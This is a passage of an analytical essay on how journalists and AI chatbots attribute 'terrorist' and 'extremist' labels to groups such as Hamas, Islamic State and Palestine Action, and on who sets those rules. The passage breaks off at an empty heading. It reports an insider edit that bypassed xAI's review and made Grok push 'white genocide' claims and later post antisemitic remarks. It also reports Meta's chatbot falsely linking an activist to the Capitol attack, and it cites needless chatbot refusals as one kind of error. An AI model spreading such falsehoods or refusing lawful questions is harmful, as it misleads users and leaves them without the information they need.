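On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages. The BBC mostly called them "militants", and within days several British ministers demanded that it call them terrorists. Tobitt (2023), in *BBC defends decision not to use word ‘terrorist’ in Hamas reporting*, records that the defence secretary, Grant Shapps, told the BBC to find its "moral compass". Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, said the broadcaster needed to explain itself. ITV News had meanwhile referred, without attribution, to "terror attacks by Hamas fighters", a phrase that labels the attacks but not the organisation.

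John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, gave the best-known defence of this view in *Why BBC doesn't call Hamas militants 'terrorists'*. He wrote that the BBC often reported governments' condemnation of Hamas as terrorist and interviewed people who used the word, but "we don't say it in our voice". He traced the rule to the Second World War, when the BBC told broadcasters not to call the Nazis evil, and said the BBC had kept it despite heavy government pressure during the IRA's bombing campaign. The rule allows strong moral language about acts, and Simpson called the October killings "atrocities" and "murder", but it doesn't allow such language about organisations. Many of the BBC's critics thought this distinction perverse.

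On 20 October the BBC's director-general met the Board of Deputies of British Jews. The BBC said afterwards that it had stopped using "militant" as its default description of Hamas some days earlier, because it was finding the word less accurate as events developed. *BBC boss told of Jewish community's outrage over Hamas language* (Fox, 2023) reports that the BBC would continue to call Hamas an organisation proscribed as terrorist by the British government and others. The BBC kept its ban on using "terrorist" without attribution.

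In June 2025 a BBC News presenter called Hamas "the terror group" on air. A viewer complained, and the complaints unit found a breach of editorial standards, which the presenter could have avoided by attributing the description. The Jewish Chronicle's *BBC says it was wrong for news presenter to call Hamas terror* also lists three occasions between 2017 and 2023 when the BBC seems to have broken its own rule by referring to "terror attack survivors", a "homegrown terrorist" and the "Westminster Terror Attack". All three concerned attacks in Britain. Perhaps staff saw no need for attribution because hardly anyone in the audience would have disagreed, but the pattern also supports the complaint that the BBC is readier to use the word when the victims are British.

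The argument continues. Katz (2026) reports in *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* that on 2 December 2026 the BBC's board appointed a panel of five to review its coverage of the conflict up to October 2025. Arab News' *BBC criticizes news presenter for calling Hamas a ‘terror group’* (2025) reports that both pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian groups have accused the BBC of bias. An organisation can make mistakes in both directions, so complaints from both sides don't necessarily show balance, although broadcasters sometimes treat them as a sign of it.

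### Choosing whom to quote

"Hamas, which the British government bans as a terrorist organisation" and "Hamas, which Turkey's president called a liberation group in October 2023" are both accurate. A writer who always uses the same one follows the rule on attribution but still steers readers toward one view of the group.

Sometimes the choice of source means deferring to the state. In February 2020 a German gunman shot nine people dead in two shisha bars in Hanau, and readers complained that the Guardian had not immediately called it a terrorist attack. Its editors said they wait for the authorities to call an act terrorism before doing so themselves, according to iMediaEthics' *How the Guardian decides to call an attack 'terrorism'*. The paper's readers' editor attributed the delay to caution rather than double standards. But if the authorities are slower to use the word for some attackers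 than for others, a newspaper with this policy will be slower too.

Attribution can also suggest whom to distrust. The phrase "the Hamas-run health ministry" identifies the source of a death toll and gives the audience a reason to doubt it. The former BBC presenter Stephen Sackur has said that editors always directed journalists to call Hamas terrorist when they cited the ministry's figures, according to the Palestinian news agency Safa's *صحفيو "بي بي سي" أُمروا بوصف حماس بـ"الإرهابية".. والهيئة تفتح تحقيقًا* (2026). This is one person's recollection, reported second-hand, but outsiders can check published wording for patterns. *From ‘Israeli strikes’ to ‘Hamas-run’* (Overton, 2026) examined 26,838 headlines from the BBC's YouTube videos to see how often they named Israel, Iran or Russia as the attacker and when they used labels such as "Hamas-run". Researchers could examine a chatbot's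 answers similarly.

Defenders of attribution can reply that a developer can set rules for choosing sources. It could prefer bodies that know the group and publish their criterion, and quote them in proportion to how many informed people share their view. Selection would still be a judgement, but readers could see it. Someone who reads "the SPLC lists it as a hate group" can look up what the SPLC's critics think, while someone who reads "it is a hate group" doesn't know whose judgement to check. The reply is weaker for a chatbot that quotes whichever pages its search tool ranks highest, because then neither the developer nor the reader has chosen the sources.

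### When plain description becomes euphemism

Three days after the Hamas attack, Jon Sopel, who had followed the BBC's guidelines for years as one of its journalists, wrote that they "have the effect of sanitising" (*BBC row erupts as John Simpson fires back*, Daily Express, 2023). Reuters drew the same complaint in 2001, when it described the September 11 attacks as "suicide plane attacks". The Christian Science Monitor's *When is 'terrorist' a subjective term?* reports that Rich Noyes of the conservative Media Research Center objected that a journalist who won't call the attacks terrorist is "not telling the truth".

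The objection is convincing against "militant". AP defended the word by citing a dictionary definition, "ready and willing to fight", but that would also describe most soldiers, and it doesn't distinguish a man who ambushes an army patrol from one who shoots a family.

The objection that neutral wording sanitises violence is less convincing when the description is specific. A BBC headline from that first week, on a report by its international editor Jeremy Bowen, was about a village "where Hamas militants killed families in their homes". "Militants" is a bland word, but the rest of the phrase does not sanitise the killings.

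| Wording | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| "Militants attacked southern Israel." | Armed people carried out an attack |
| "Terrorists attacked southern Israel." | The writer puts the attackers in a category, without giving the criterion |
| "Hamas gunmen killed families in their homes and took hostages." | Who did what, and to whom |
| "Britain bans Hamas as a terrorist organisation." | The group's legal status in one country |

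Readers learn more from the third and fourth sentences together than from the word "terrorists". The view therefore depends on models including the specifics. A chatbot trained to be cautious about politics might soften the description along with the label, and an answer that mentioned only "violent incidents" would deserve Sopel's criticism.

### The harm in a list of accusations

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a small campaign group by reporting that a watchdog lists it as a hate group, a newspaper has called it extremist and a member of parliament has compared it to fascists. Each statement may be accurate, and the chatbot has endorsed none of them, but most readers will still conclude that the group is probably extremist. In many legal systems, someone who repeats an accusation is not protected from liability just by naming the accuser.

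Under Reuters' standards, journalists must not present allegations as fact and must give the subjects of such stories a chance to respond. A chatbot cannot contact a group for comment, but it can look for a published reply and include it. For example, any mention of the SPLC's listing of the Dustin Inman Society would include D.A. King's statement that he opposed only illegal immigration.

Several accusations may also come from one source. A platform's list may copy a government's, and dozens of news articles may repeat a single listing by the SPLC. A model that counted each article as a separate judgement would overstate how many organisations had reached that judgement independently. It would do better to report one documented judgement, with its date and reasons, than to list everyone who has used the label.

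Attributing every label may not be enough for obscure groups. If nearly everything on the web about a group comes from its opponents, an answer made up of attributed statements will mostly repeat their accusations. The chatbot can then do little more than report what the group has verifiably done and say that its critics wrote most of the available material.

### False balance

Shapps complained in 2023, among other things, that the BBC implied "some sort of equivalence" between the two sides. Attributing a label can create that impression unintentionally. If a chatbot writes "The United States considers Islamic State a terrorist organisation", the sentence is true, but a reader who knows little about the subject may suppose that other countries disagree, when hardly any do.

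Attribution can also make established facts look disputed. Grom (2026), in *BBC Arabic using a terrorist as a source?*, accuses the BBC's Arabic service of presenting acts that Palestinian attackers have proudly admitted as claims made by Israel or the United States. His main example is Ahlam Tamimi, who pleaded guilty to her part in the 2001 bombing of a Jerusalem restaurant. The article is an opinion piece in a newspaper that often criticises the BBC, but any writer who attributes by habit risks making the mistake he describes. Writing that Israel "accuses" someone of an act is misleading when that person has admitted it and a court has convicted them of it.

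Organisations that attribute labels generally accept that balance has limits. Reuters' standards allow less space for "the perpetrator of an atrocity or the leader of a fringe political group" than for victims or mainstream parties. Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives the example of an article that sets Simon Wiesenthal's account of the Holocaust against David Irving's denial. Both views are accurately attributed, but naming one person for each badly misrepresents what historians think.

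Defenders of attribution can answer their critics that a model should report how many informed people share a judgement, and should drop the attribution if almost none of them disagree. This concedes that some labels do not need attribution, so the developer needs a way to tell a genuine dispute from a nominal one.

### A test for a genuine dispute

A developer could ask three questions about the disagreement over a group:

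- **Who disagrees?** A dissenter should know the group and give reasons. The group's own denial belongs in the answer, but almost every accused group denies the charge, so a denial alone does not make its status disputed.
- **Do they share the facts?** If one side thinks a massacre happened and the other thinks it did not, the model should first report the evidence for the massacre. The label can wait.
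- **Do they apply different criteria, or do they merely have an interest?** One check is whether the dissenter applies the same criterion to groups it dislikes. A government that excuses bombings only by its allies has an interest. One that excludes property damage from terrorism, whoever causes it, has a criterion.

Nearly every government has some interest in how people describe an armed group, though it may also have a sincere criterion. An interest is a reason to examine a dissenter's argument more closely, but the argument may still be good.

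#### Islamic State

Almost no informed body outside Islamic State's own circle denies that it is a terrorist organisation. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on it, and the United States and Iran have both fought it as a terrorist group despite their hostility to each other. The main facts are not in doubt either, because the group filmed many of its killings of prisoners and published the videos.

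Islamic State's supporters apply a different criterion, since they believe their religion permits the killings. But that belief concerns whether the violence was right, and it does not conflict with calling the violence terrorism. Islamic State even titled a series of attack instructions in its magazine *Rumiyah* "Just Terror Tactics".

By this test, a chatbot may call Islamic State a terrorist organisation in its own voice, but it should add the reason, for example that the group deliberately kills civilians to spread fear and impose its rule. AP's 2023 wording would not allow the unattributed label even here. The journalism institute Poynter (2014) reported that AP settled on "the Islamic State group" in 2014, after using phrases such as "jihadi fighters". AP added "group" so that readers would not mistake the organisation for a recognised state.

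AP's stricter rule has an advantage over the test, because an editor who bans an unattributed word for everyone never has to explain using it for one group and not another. A developer that makes an exception for Islamic State will face demands for more exceptions. Still, the BBC's lapses over attacks in Britain suggest that a total ban is hard to keep once a label seems obvious to writers. A developer that writes down when its models may use a label can at least defend the exceptions, which is difficult if they arise by accident.

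#### Hamas

Hamas is a much harder case. Britain, the United States and the European Union all designate it a terrorist organisation. Brazil's government said in October 2023 that it follows the UN's list, which did not include Hamas, and Turkey's president rejected the label. Both are informed dissenters, although Brazil's government has not necessarily made its own judgement if it only follows the UN's list.

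Most of the facts about 7 October are well established. Hamas has denied that it set out to kill civilians, but a UN commission of inquiry found in 2024 that its military wing and other armed groups deliberately killed them. A chatbot can report those killings as fact. It should not write "Israel says civilians died", which would repeat the mistake that Grom describes.

The remaining disagreement involves both criteria and interests. The Arab League's 1998 convention on terrorism exempts armed struggle against foreign occupation, while British law makes no exception for a just cause. This difference in criteria is close to the philosophers' argument over whether a good cause can keep violent methods from being extremist. But the states that wrote the exemption had the Palestinians in mind, so it also served their politics. Israel also has an interest, as Hamas's enemy in war. Norway stopped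 aligning itself with the EU's terrorist list in 2006 because it wanted to remain a neutral go-between in peace talks, a reason that implies no view of what terrorism is.

Someone who thinks no cause can justify deliberately killing civilians will see the exemption as an excuse rather than a criterion, and will want the chatbot to use the label outright. The laws of war support part of that argument, since they forbid such killing whatever the cause. But those laws do not define when a whole organisation is terrorist, and Hamas also governed Gaza and ran its hospitals and schools.

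The better answer under this test therefore states the acts plainly and attributes the label: "Hamas killed hundreds of civilians and took hostages on 7 October 2023. Britain, the United States and the European Union designate it a terrorist organisation. Some other governments do not, and a few regard it as a resistance movement."

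## Who decides in practice: developers, governments and complainants

At present, a chatbot's developer usually decides how it describes Hamas. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, have published rules for political answers. The rules cover opinions and disagreement, but they do not define "extremist" or specify a list of groups it applies to.

### What the developers have written

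Anthropic's instructions are the most detailed. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page of the company's documentation, reproduces the English system prompt of 9 November 2026 for Claude Opus 5. If a user asks who a politician or party is, Claude should describe "what they have actually said and done, favorable or not", without volunteering arguments from critics or supporters. If the user asks for a judgement, Claude should give the arguments that real critics or supporters make, then a few sentences for the other side. It should state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, but give "no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested".

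This comes close to the view that models should report a movement's conduct and attribute labels to those who apply them, except that Claude mentions critics only on request. That exception could matter a lot for the AfD. The classification by Germany's intelligence service is more than a critic's argument, but it isn't something the party said or did, and the prompt does not settle how to treat it. A user who asks "What is the AfD?" will learn of the classification if Claude treats it as a plain fact about the party, but will have to ask for criticism if Claude treats it as that.

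The passage covers politicians, candidates and parties but does not mention protest groups, campaigns or loose movements, so it applies to the AfD but not to Palestine Action or antifa. For such groups, Claude has only general rules about withholding its own opinions and giving a fair overview. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which reproduces the September prompt for a different model, contains only the general rules, even for parties.

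In November 2025 Anthropic's instructions also included "using neutral terminology", according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025). The Opus 5 prompt does not contain that phrase, but the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 has a similar principle. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the constitution as requiring equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour for different political viewpoints.

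Neutral terms are harder to find for groups than for policies. A writer can usually find a term for a tax that both its supporters and opponents accept. Calling Hamas "terrorist" offends one side, and calling it "militant" offends the other. Many political scientists use "far-right" as an ordinary classification, but someone who votes for a party described that way may hear it as an insult.

OpenAI's rule is closer to newsroom practice. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a model discussing sensitive topics should "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources" and give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If there is no valid opposing view, the model should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". The rule does not mention political groups specifically, and OpenAI does not say whether it considers "extremist"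 a subjective term, though most readers would.

The quoted wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning the objectivity rule. The August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help with a question such as "Why hasn't Britain banned this terrorist group?", whose premise is that the group is terrorist.

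xAI, which Elon Musk founded, took a different approach with its chatbot Grok. A copy of its instructions posted online, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), tells the model to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media and X users are biased". Grok should be willing to make politically incorrect claims if it has good empirical evidence for them. If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the restriction and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

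These instructions discourage Grok from relying on attribution. If Grok has to treat a newspaper's label as biased, it must weigh the evidence itself, and is then more likely to apply or reject the label in its own voice. xAI has often revised Grok's instructions, so the July 2025 wording shows the company's approach that summer but may not reflect how Grok answers now.

| Rule | Probable answer to "Is Palestine Action extremist?" | What the rule leaves open |
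|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | An overview of the positions, without a verdict | Whether the instructions on parties extend to a protest group |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The label with a source, such as the British ban | Which source comes first |
| xAI, July 2025 | Grok's own reading of the evidence | What definition Grok uses |

### Bans on helping violent extremists

Developers also restrict what users can get a model to do for a violent group. OpenAI forbids its models from producing content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". Users and businesses cannot override this rule, though they can override the one on objectivity. A campaign group could build a chatbot on OpenAI's models that calls its opponents extremist, but could not have it write recruitment material for Islamic State. OpenAI still allows news reporting, history and education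 about violent groups.

OpenAI's worked examples are the best clue to whose criterion it uses. One suggested answer describes Islamic State as "a designated terrorist organization" without saying who designated it. Another names the United States, the United Nations and the European Union. Elsewhere, OpenAI calls Stalin a "violent extremist". He died decades before the modern terrorist lists began, so that label must rest on his record, and the suggested answer mentions the millions of deaths his policies caused.

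Following official lists and judging a group by its record give the same result for Islamic State, but they could give different results for a disputed movement. If a user asked ChatGPT for a speech praising Palestine Action, a model that follows official lists would refuse because of the British ban. For a model that goes by the group's record, the answer would depend on whether wrecking factory equipment counts as violence. A refusal that mentioned extremism would tell the user that the model classes the group as extremist, as clearly as a "yes" to a direct question.

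Anthropic's prompt focuses on positions rather than groups, so it does not need a list of organisations. It allows Claude to decline to argue for "very extreme positions", such as endangering children or targeted political violence. Claude could make the best case for a banned group's political aims while refusing to defend its attacks. A British user who published that case might still be inviting support for a proscribed group.

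### How an owner or employee can change the rules

Someone inside a company can quickly alter a chatbot's political answers, as happened with Grok in 2025. In February, users of X, Musk's social network, found that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, according to PolitiFact. On 14 May, another unauthorised change led Grok to raise "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an edit that had bypassed its review process, did not name the person responsible, and began publishing Grok's prompts.

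Publishing Grok's prompts did not fully solve the problem. In early July, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI told the model to distrust the media and to accept politically incorrect claims. Grok soon began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people "who are politically correct", but Willison found that line nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published.

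Other companies have more elaborate procedures. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. It also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's constitution does not specify who has to approve amendments. He thinks it is too early to make the text hard to change, which is reasonable for a document that is still developing. But because the approver is unspecified, the criterion for describing a group could change without the group knowing who changed it.

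### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The models they buy must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

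The exception for visible judgements could favour attribution. If a model names the watchdog behind a label, or the developer publishes its own criterion, the developer has a good argument that nothing is hidden. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes a difficulty with the government's idea of neutrality, which is that the order defines bias partly by the government's own positions on disputed matters, including diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

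The order does not mention extremist groups. But two months after signing it, Trump declared antifa a domestic terrorist organisation, and soon afterwards the FBI's director called the SPLC a partisan smear machine. An official could plausibly consider an answer ideological if it relies on the SPLC, or untruthful if it plays down the antifa declaration. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to take those reactions into account even if nobody in government complains.

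The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. It told agencies to put the two principles into contracts and to obtain basic documents from sellers, including their usage policies and technical descriptions of their models. Sellers must also give federal users a way to report answers that break the principles. A civil servant who thinks a chatbot has mislabelled a movement can therefore complain, but the guidance doesn't give the movement that right.

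It is hard to tell how far the order changed the rules for the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions to avoid the “woke AI” label* infers that Anthropic was adapting Claude to American political demands. Its evidence is that the company's training rewards answers that may mention "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The timing weakens this inference, because Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order. Roytburg's article originally got this wrong and was later corrected.

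Companies still faced political pressure. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. The company published its test of political bias, on which Claude scored well, a week before the budget office's deadline. Axios reports that technology companies were already changing their policies in response to Republican complaints before Trump signed the order. The order may therefore have affected which work companies publicised and how urgently they did it more than their basic principles.

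### China and India

The Chinese government directly regulates what generative AI services tell the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, these services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, or that promotes terrorism or extremism. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

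A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the assessment involves. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Its model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set, which included questions about China's political system and history. The model therefore had to discuss China in an acceptable way, and a developer could not pass by training it to avoid politics altogether.

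A chatbot serving the Chinese public can hardly reject the government's label for a movement such as Falun Gong, a spiritual group that Beijing banned in 1999 and calls an "evil cult". Some of the effect may reach users abroad, because developers elsewhere build products on Chinese models that anyone can download. Those developers can retrain the models but may not think to check how the models describe a banned religious movement.

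OpenAI, by contrast, treats refusal to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda". Its example of a forbidden answer to a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre begins "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope". The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became known for deflecting such questions with the same words.

Democratic governments have also objected to particular answers. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini's answer was that some experts had characterised his policies as fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. The government then advised companies to get permission before offering unreliable models to the public, though it dropped that requirement within two weeks. The answer had attributed the label, if only to "some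 experts", so attribution does not protect a developer from a government that objects to the label itself.

### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Individuals can influence the rules too. Robby Starbuck, an American activist against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025. According to KION, a Californian television station, he said Meta's chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told users that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled in August.

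Under the settlement, Starbuck became a consultant to Meta. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he was to work with the company's product policy team on political bias and invented information. He and Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in a joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" on both since Starbuck first raised the problem. Starbuck would not tell an interviewer whether Meta had paid him, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*. He later sued Google.

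The remedy went well beyond the complaint. Whether Starbuck was at the Capitol is a question of fact, and Meta could have corrected the error without asking his opinion on anything else. He has strong views on political bias, and his opponents have different ones. Meta did not announce a similar role for a supporter of the diversity programmes he campaigns against.

Meta's decision has some merit, because a person whom a chatbot has falsely described knows more than most about how such errors happen and how hard they are to get corrected. Meta had also adopted the goal of reducing bias before the settlement. In April 2025 it wrote that its models should be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Neither Meta nor the activist has identified a rule that Meta changed on his advice, so his influence is unknown.

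The precedent still favours complainants who can afford a lawsuit and attract publicity. A small religious group in a country where Meta has no office could be the subject of an equally false answer and have no practical way to get the company's attention.

### Who has the authority to set criteria

An elected government has a mandate that no company has, but it also has an interest in how disputed movements are described, because many of them oppose it and some compete with it for votes. Its mandate also covers only its own country, while the same chatbot may answer users in many countries. The American order avoids part of the problem because the government is acting as a customer and may choose what it buys. But few customers are as large, and a company may find it cheaper to apply the government's preferences to all users than to maintain a separate model.

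Developers answer to customers and owners. Users who think a chatbot is biased can switch to a competitor, which gives a company some reason to be fair. But this pressure protects popular movements better than unpopular ones. A group with 500 members is too small to affect a company's sales, and most users will never notice when an answer about it is wrong. Owners have much more influence, as the episode with Musk's name suggests.

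OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern may also explain why the company does not define extremism. However, if no one at a company chooses a criterion, the model will take one from its training text or search results. OpenAI also lists keeping its "license to operate" among the goals behind the Model Spec, so it has reason to avoid answers that powerful critics would resent.

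Experts know the movements better than ministers or software companies do, but they are unelected. They also disagree with each other, so a developer that chooses Berger over Schmid has already largely decided which movements count as extremist. Many experts work for governments or for monitoring organisations, which have interests of their own.

OpenAI has also consulted the public, and its September 2025 revision incorporated some of the responses. Public consultation makes a rule more legitimate and works well for questions such as how cautious a chatbot should be. It is less suited to deciding which groups are extremist, because a majority may dislike a small movement. For example, a popular vote in Russia on the status of Jehovah's Witnesses would do little to help them.

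These parties can answer different questions. A government is the authority on whether it has banned a group, and Berger is the authority on what his definition requires. A movement can state its aims, but that does not prove it is sincere. The developer has to decide which of these facts an answer includes and when the model may apply a label without attributing it to a source. Because the developer has no special mandate to decide this, it matters whether outsiders can see and challenge its decisions.

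### Published criteria, appeals and outside review

If a developer publishes its criterion, people can tell whether a bad answer is a mistake or a policy. OpenAI gives this as a reason for publishing the Model Spec. Publication also lets outside researchers test models against the text. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers and found that compliance with the developers' own rules differed by up to 20 percentage points between companies. The test used the developers' own models as judges, so it could miss an error that a model and its judge share.

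Current rules are too general for a good test of how models describe disputed movements. A researcher cannot tell whether Claude was right to omit the AfD's classification if Anthropic has not decided whether that classification counts as a fact or a criticism. A useful rule would settle that point, specify which country's designation takes precedence, and include examples that are harder to classify than Islamic State. The developer would also have to publish everything relevant, which neither Anthropic nor xAI has always done.

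An appeal route would help the people whom an answer describes. Users can already complain. For example, the Opus 5 prompt lets Claude point dissatisfied users to a thumbs-down button that sends feedback to Anthropic. But a movement may not know how a chatbot describes it to users. European data protection law gives individuals, but not organisations, the right to demand the correction of inaccurate personal data.

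A developer could let a group submit a model's answer, identify the error and supply evidence, and could commit to replying with reasons by a fixed date. Some complaints would be easy to resolve, such as one showing that a court had lifted a ban or that the SPLC had never listed the group. The developer could correct such errors through search or the system prompt without waiting to train a new model. Complaints about the label itself would be harder to resolve, and openly violent groups would file them too. When a group meets the published criterion, the developer would need to be able to say so and close the case.

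If appeals were open only to the groups described, the process would tend to remove labels and never add them. People whom a movement has threatened or attacked should therefore be able to report a missing label on the same terms. Otherwise a well-organised group could gradually make its description more favourable while its victims had no say.

Outside review could catch errors that nobody complains about. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Three organisations provide a broader range of opinion than one activist, but Anthropic chose them.

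Meta's Oversight Board, a more formal model, can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. Outsiders learned through its cases that Facebook had misplaced its own guidance on discussing Öcalan's imprisonment. A similar board for chatbots would have a harder job, because a chatbot's answer might change with the user or the wording of the question. The board would need to examine many answers about the same group. It would also need access to the developer's complaint records, which it could use to check whether groups with lawyers get corrections sooner than groups without them.

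## Whether models apply any criterion consistently

A board that examined many chatbot answers about the same group would need to know which differences matter. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, and most of this variation is harmless, but it is a problem when it changes the facts, the source or the label. Anyone who knows the facts can spot some errors in a single answer, but others appear only when someone compares answers about two groups or answers to two users.

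### Eight ways a description goes wrong

The answers in this table are invented, but a chatbot could plausibly give any of them.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date status | "Palestine Action is a legal protest group." (August 2025) | Britain's ban took effect the month before |
| One country's status given as universal | "HTS is no longer on the terrorist list." (August 2025) | The United States had removed it, but Britain still banned it |
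| Members' acts ascribed to the whole movement | "The AfD calls naturalised citizens 'passport Germans'." | Some party figures used the term, and how far they speak for the party is in dispute |
| A watchdog's label in the model's own voice | "The Dustin Inman Society is an anti-immigrant hate group." | This is the SPLC's judgement, and it depends on what the SPLC means by "immigrant" |
| An answer that changes with the language or wording | "Yes" to "Is Hamas a terrorist group?" and "yes" to "Is Hamas a resistance movement and not a terrorist group?" | The two answers contradict each other |
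| Unequal treatment of left and right | People who wreck machines in an arms factory are "activists", and people who wreck machines in an abortion clinic are "extremists" | The conduct is the same but the criterion has changed |
| Euphemism | "Palestine Action holds protests at arms companies." | The answer leaves out the damage |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss terrorist organisations", to a British user who asks which slogans are legal | The user needs the answer to stay within the law |

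Developers may mistake the last two for caution, but a chatbot that refuses only requests about groups on the American list applies one country's designations to users everywhere.

To judge whether a model is being inconsistent when it treats two groups differently, a reviewer has to know the criterion and the facts about both groups, because one may meet the criterion while the other does not. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, as it would be if it called every group extremist.

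### How the right answer on Palestine Action changed

The ban on Palestine Action shows how quickly an accurate answer can become outdated.

| Date of the question | Correct answer to "Is Palestine Action banned in Britain?" |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | "Not yet, but the Home Secretary has decided to ban it." |
| 1 August 2025 | "Yes, since 5 July. Inviting support for it is a crime." |
| 1 March 2026 | "Yes. The High Court has held the ban unlawful, but it remains in force." |
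| 1 July 2026 | "Yes. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban on 15 June." |

Without web search, a model whose training text ended in June 2025 would have got the second date wrong. A model with a February 2026 cut-off, asked in July 2026, might have reported that judges had held the ban unlawful but not that a higher court had since disagreed.

Web search can prevent these mistakes, but only if the model searches when it needs to. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of this using more than 600 questions about the American midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic's three example questions all mention 2026, which is a clue that the answer requires recent information. "Is Palestine Action a terrorist group?" contains no such clue, so models could well search less often for questions about movements.

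Tests of political bias may not cover answers that use web search, even though these are the most likely to have a group's current status right. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that it left such answers out because separate systems find and select the sources.

### Descriptions that change with the language

The closest existing test covers individual people rather than movements. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported.

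The researchers first made a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated the writer of its own description as neutral. The first request didn't ask for an opinion, so the models had no obvious reason to avoid revealing one. People usually ask about political groups in the same way.

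The researchers tagged each person with political ideas, such as support for the European Union or for equality, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. A single dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end. The models were more critical of the West when answering in Russian and more favourable to China when answering in Chinese.

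The country where a developer was based had a similar effect, and the two effects added up. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Descriptions of the movements these people led probably differ in the same way.

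The test has two weaknesses as evidence about labels. Each model rated its own writing, and the second prompt named the person again, so a model could have answered partly from what it already associated with that name. The ratings also measure how favourable a description is rather than how fair it is, and an accurate account of a man who ordered massacres ought to be negative. The names came from a database that lists "extremist" as an occupation, alongside philosopher and judge, so even the source data contained labels.

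The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published the study. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) quotes co-author Tijl De Bie as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use these models. De Bie also thinks that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Consistency is a more modest goal. People who disagree about how to describe Hamas neutrally can still check whether a model gives the same facts in Arabic and English.

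Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but the problem persists. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers three generations of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.2, along with Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5. It compares each model only with itself in another language, without assigning it a political identity, and finds that a model's measured ideology depends on the language. The paper does not identify a particular cause for the differences, because outsiders cannot see the training data.

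Some variation between languages is reasonable. A German answer might first mention the German authorities' view of the AfD, while an English one might start with what kind of party it is. Both could follow the same rule of starting with what the reader most likely needs. A model would be inconsistent if it called the party extremist in one language and conservative in the other, or mentioned the Cologne ruling in only one.

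### One set of categories for every armed group

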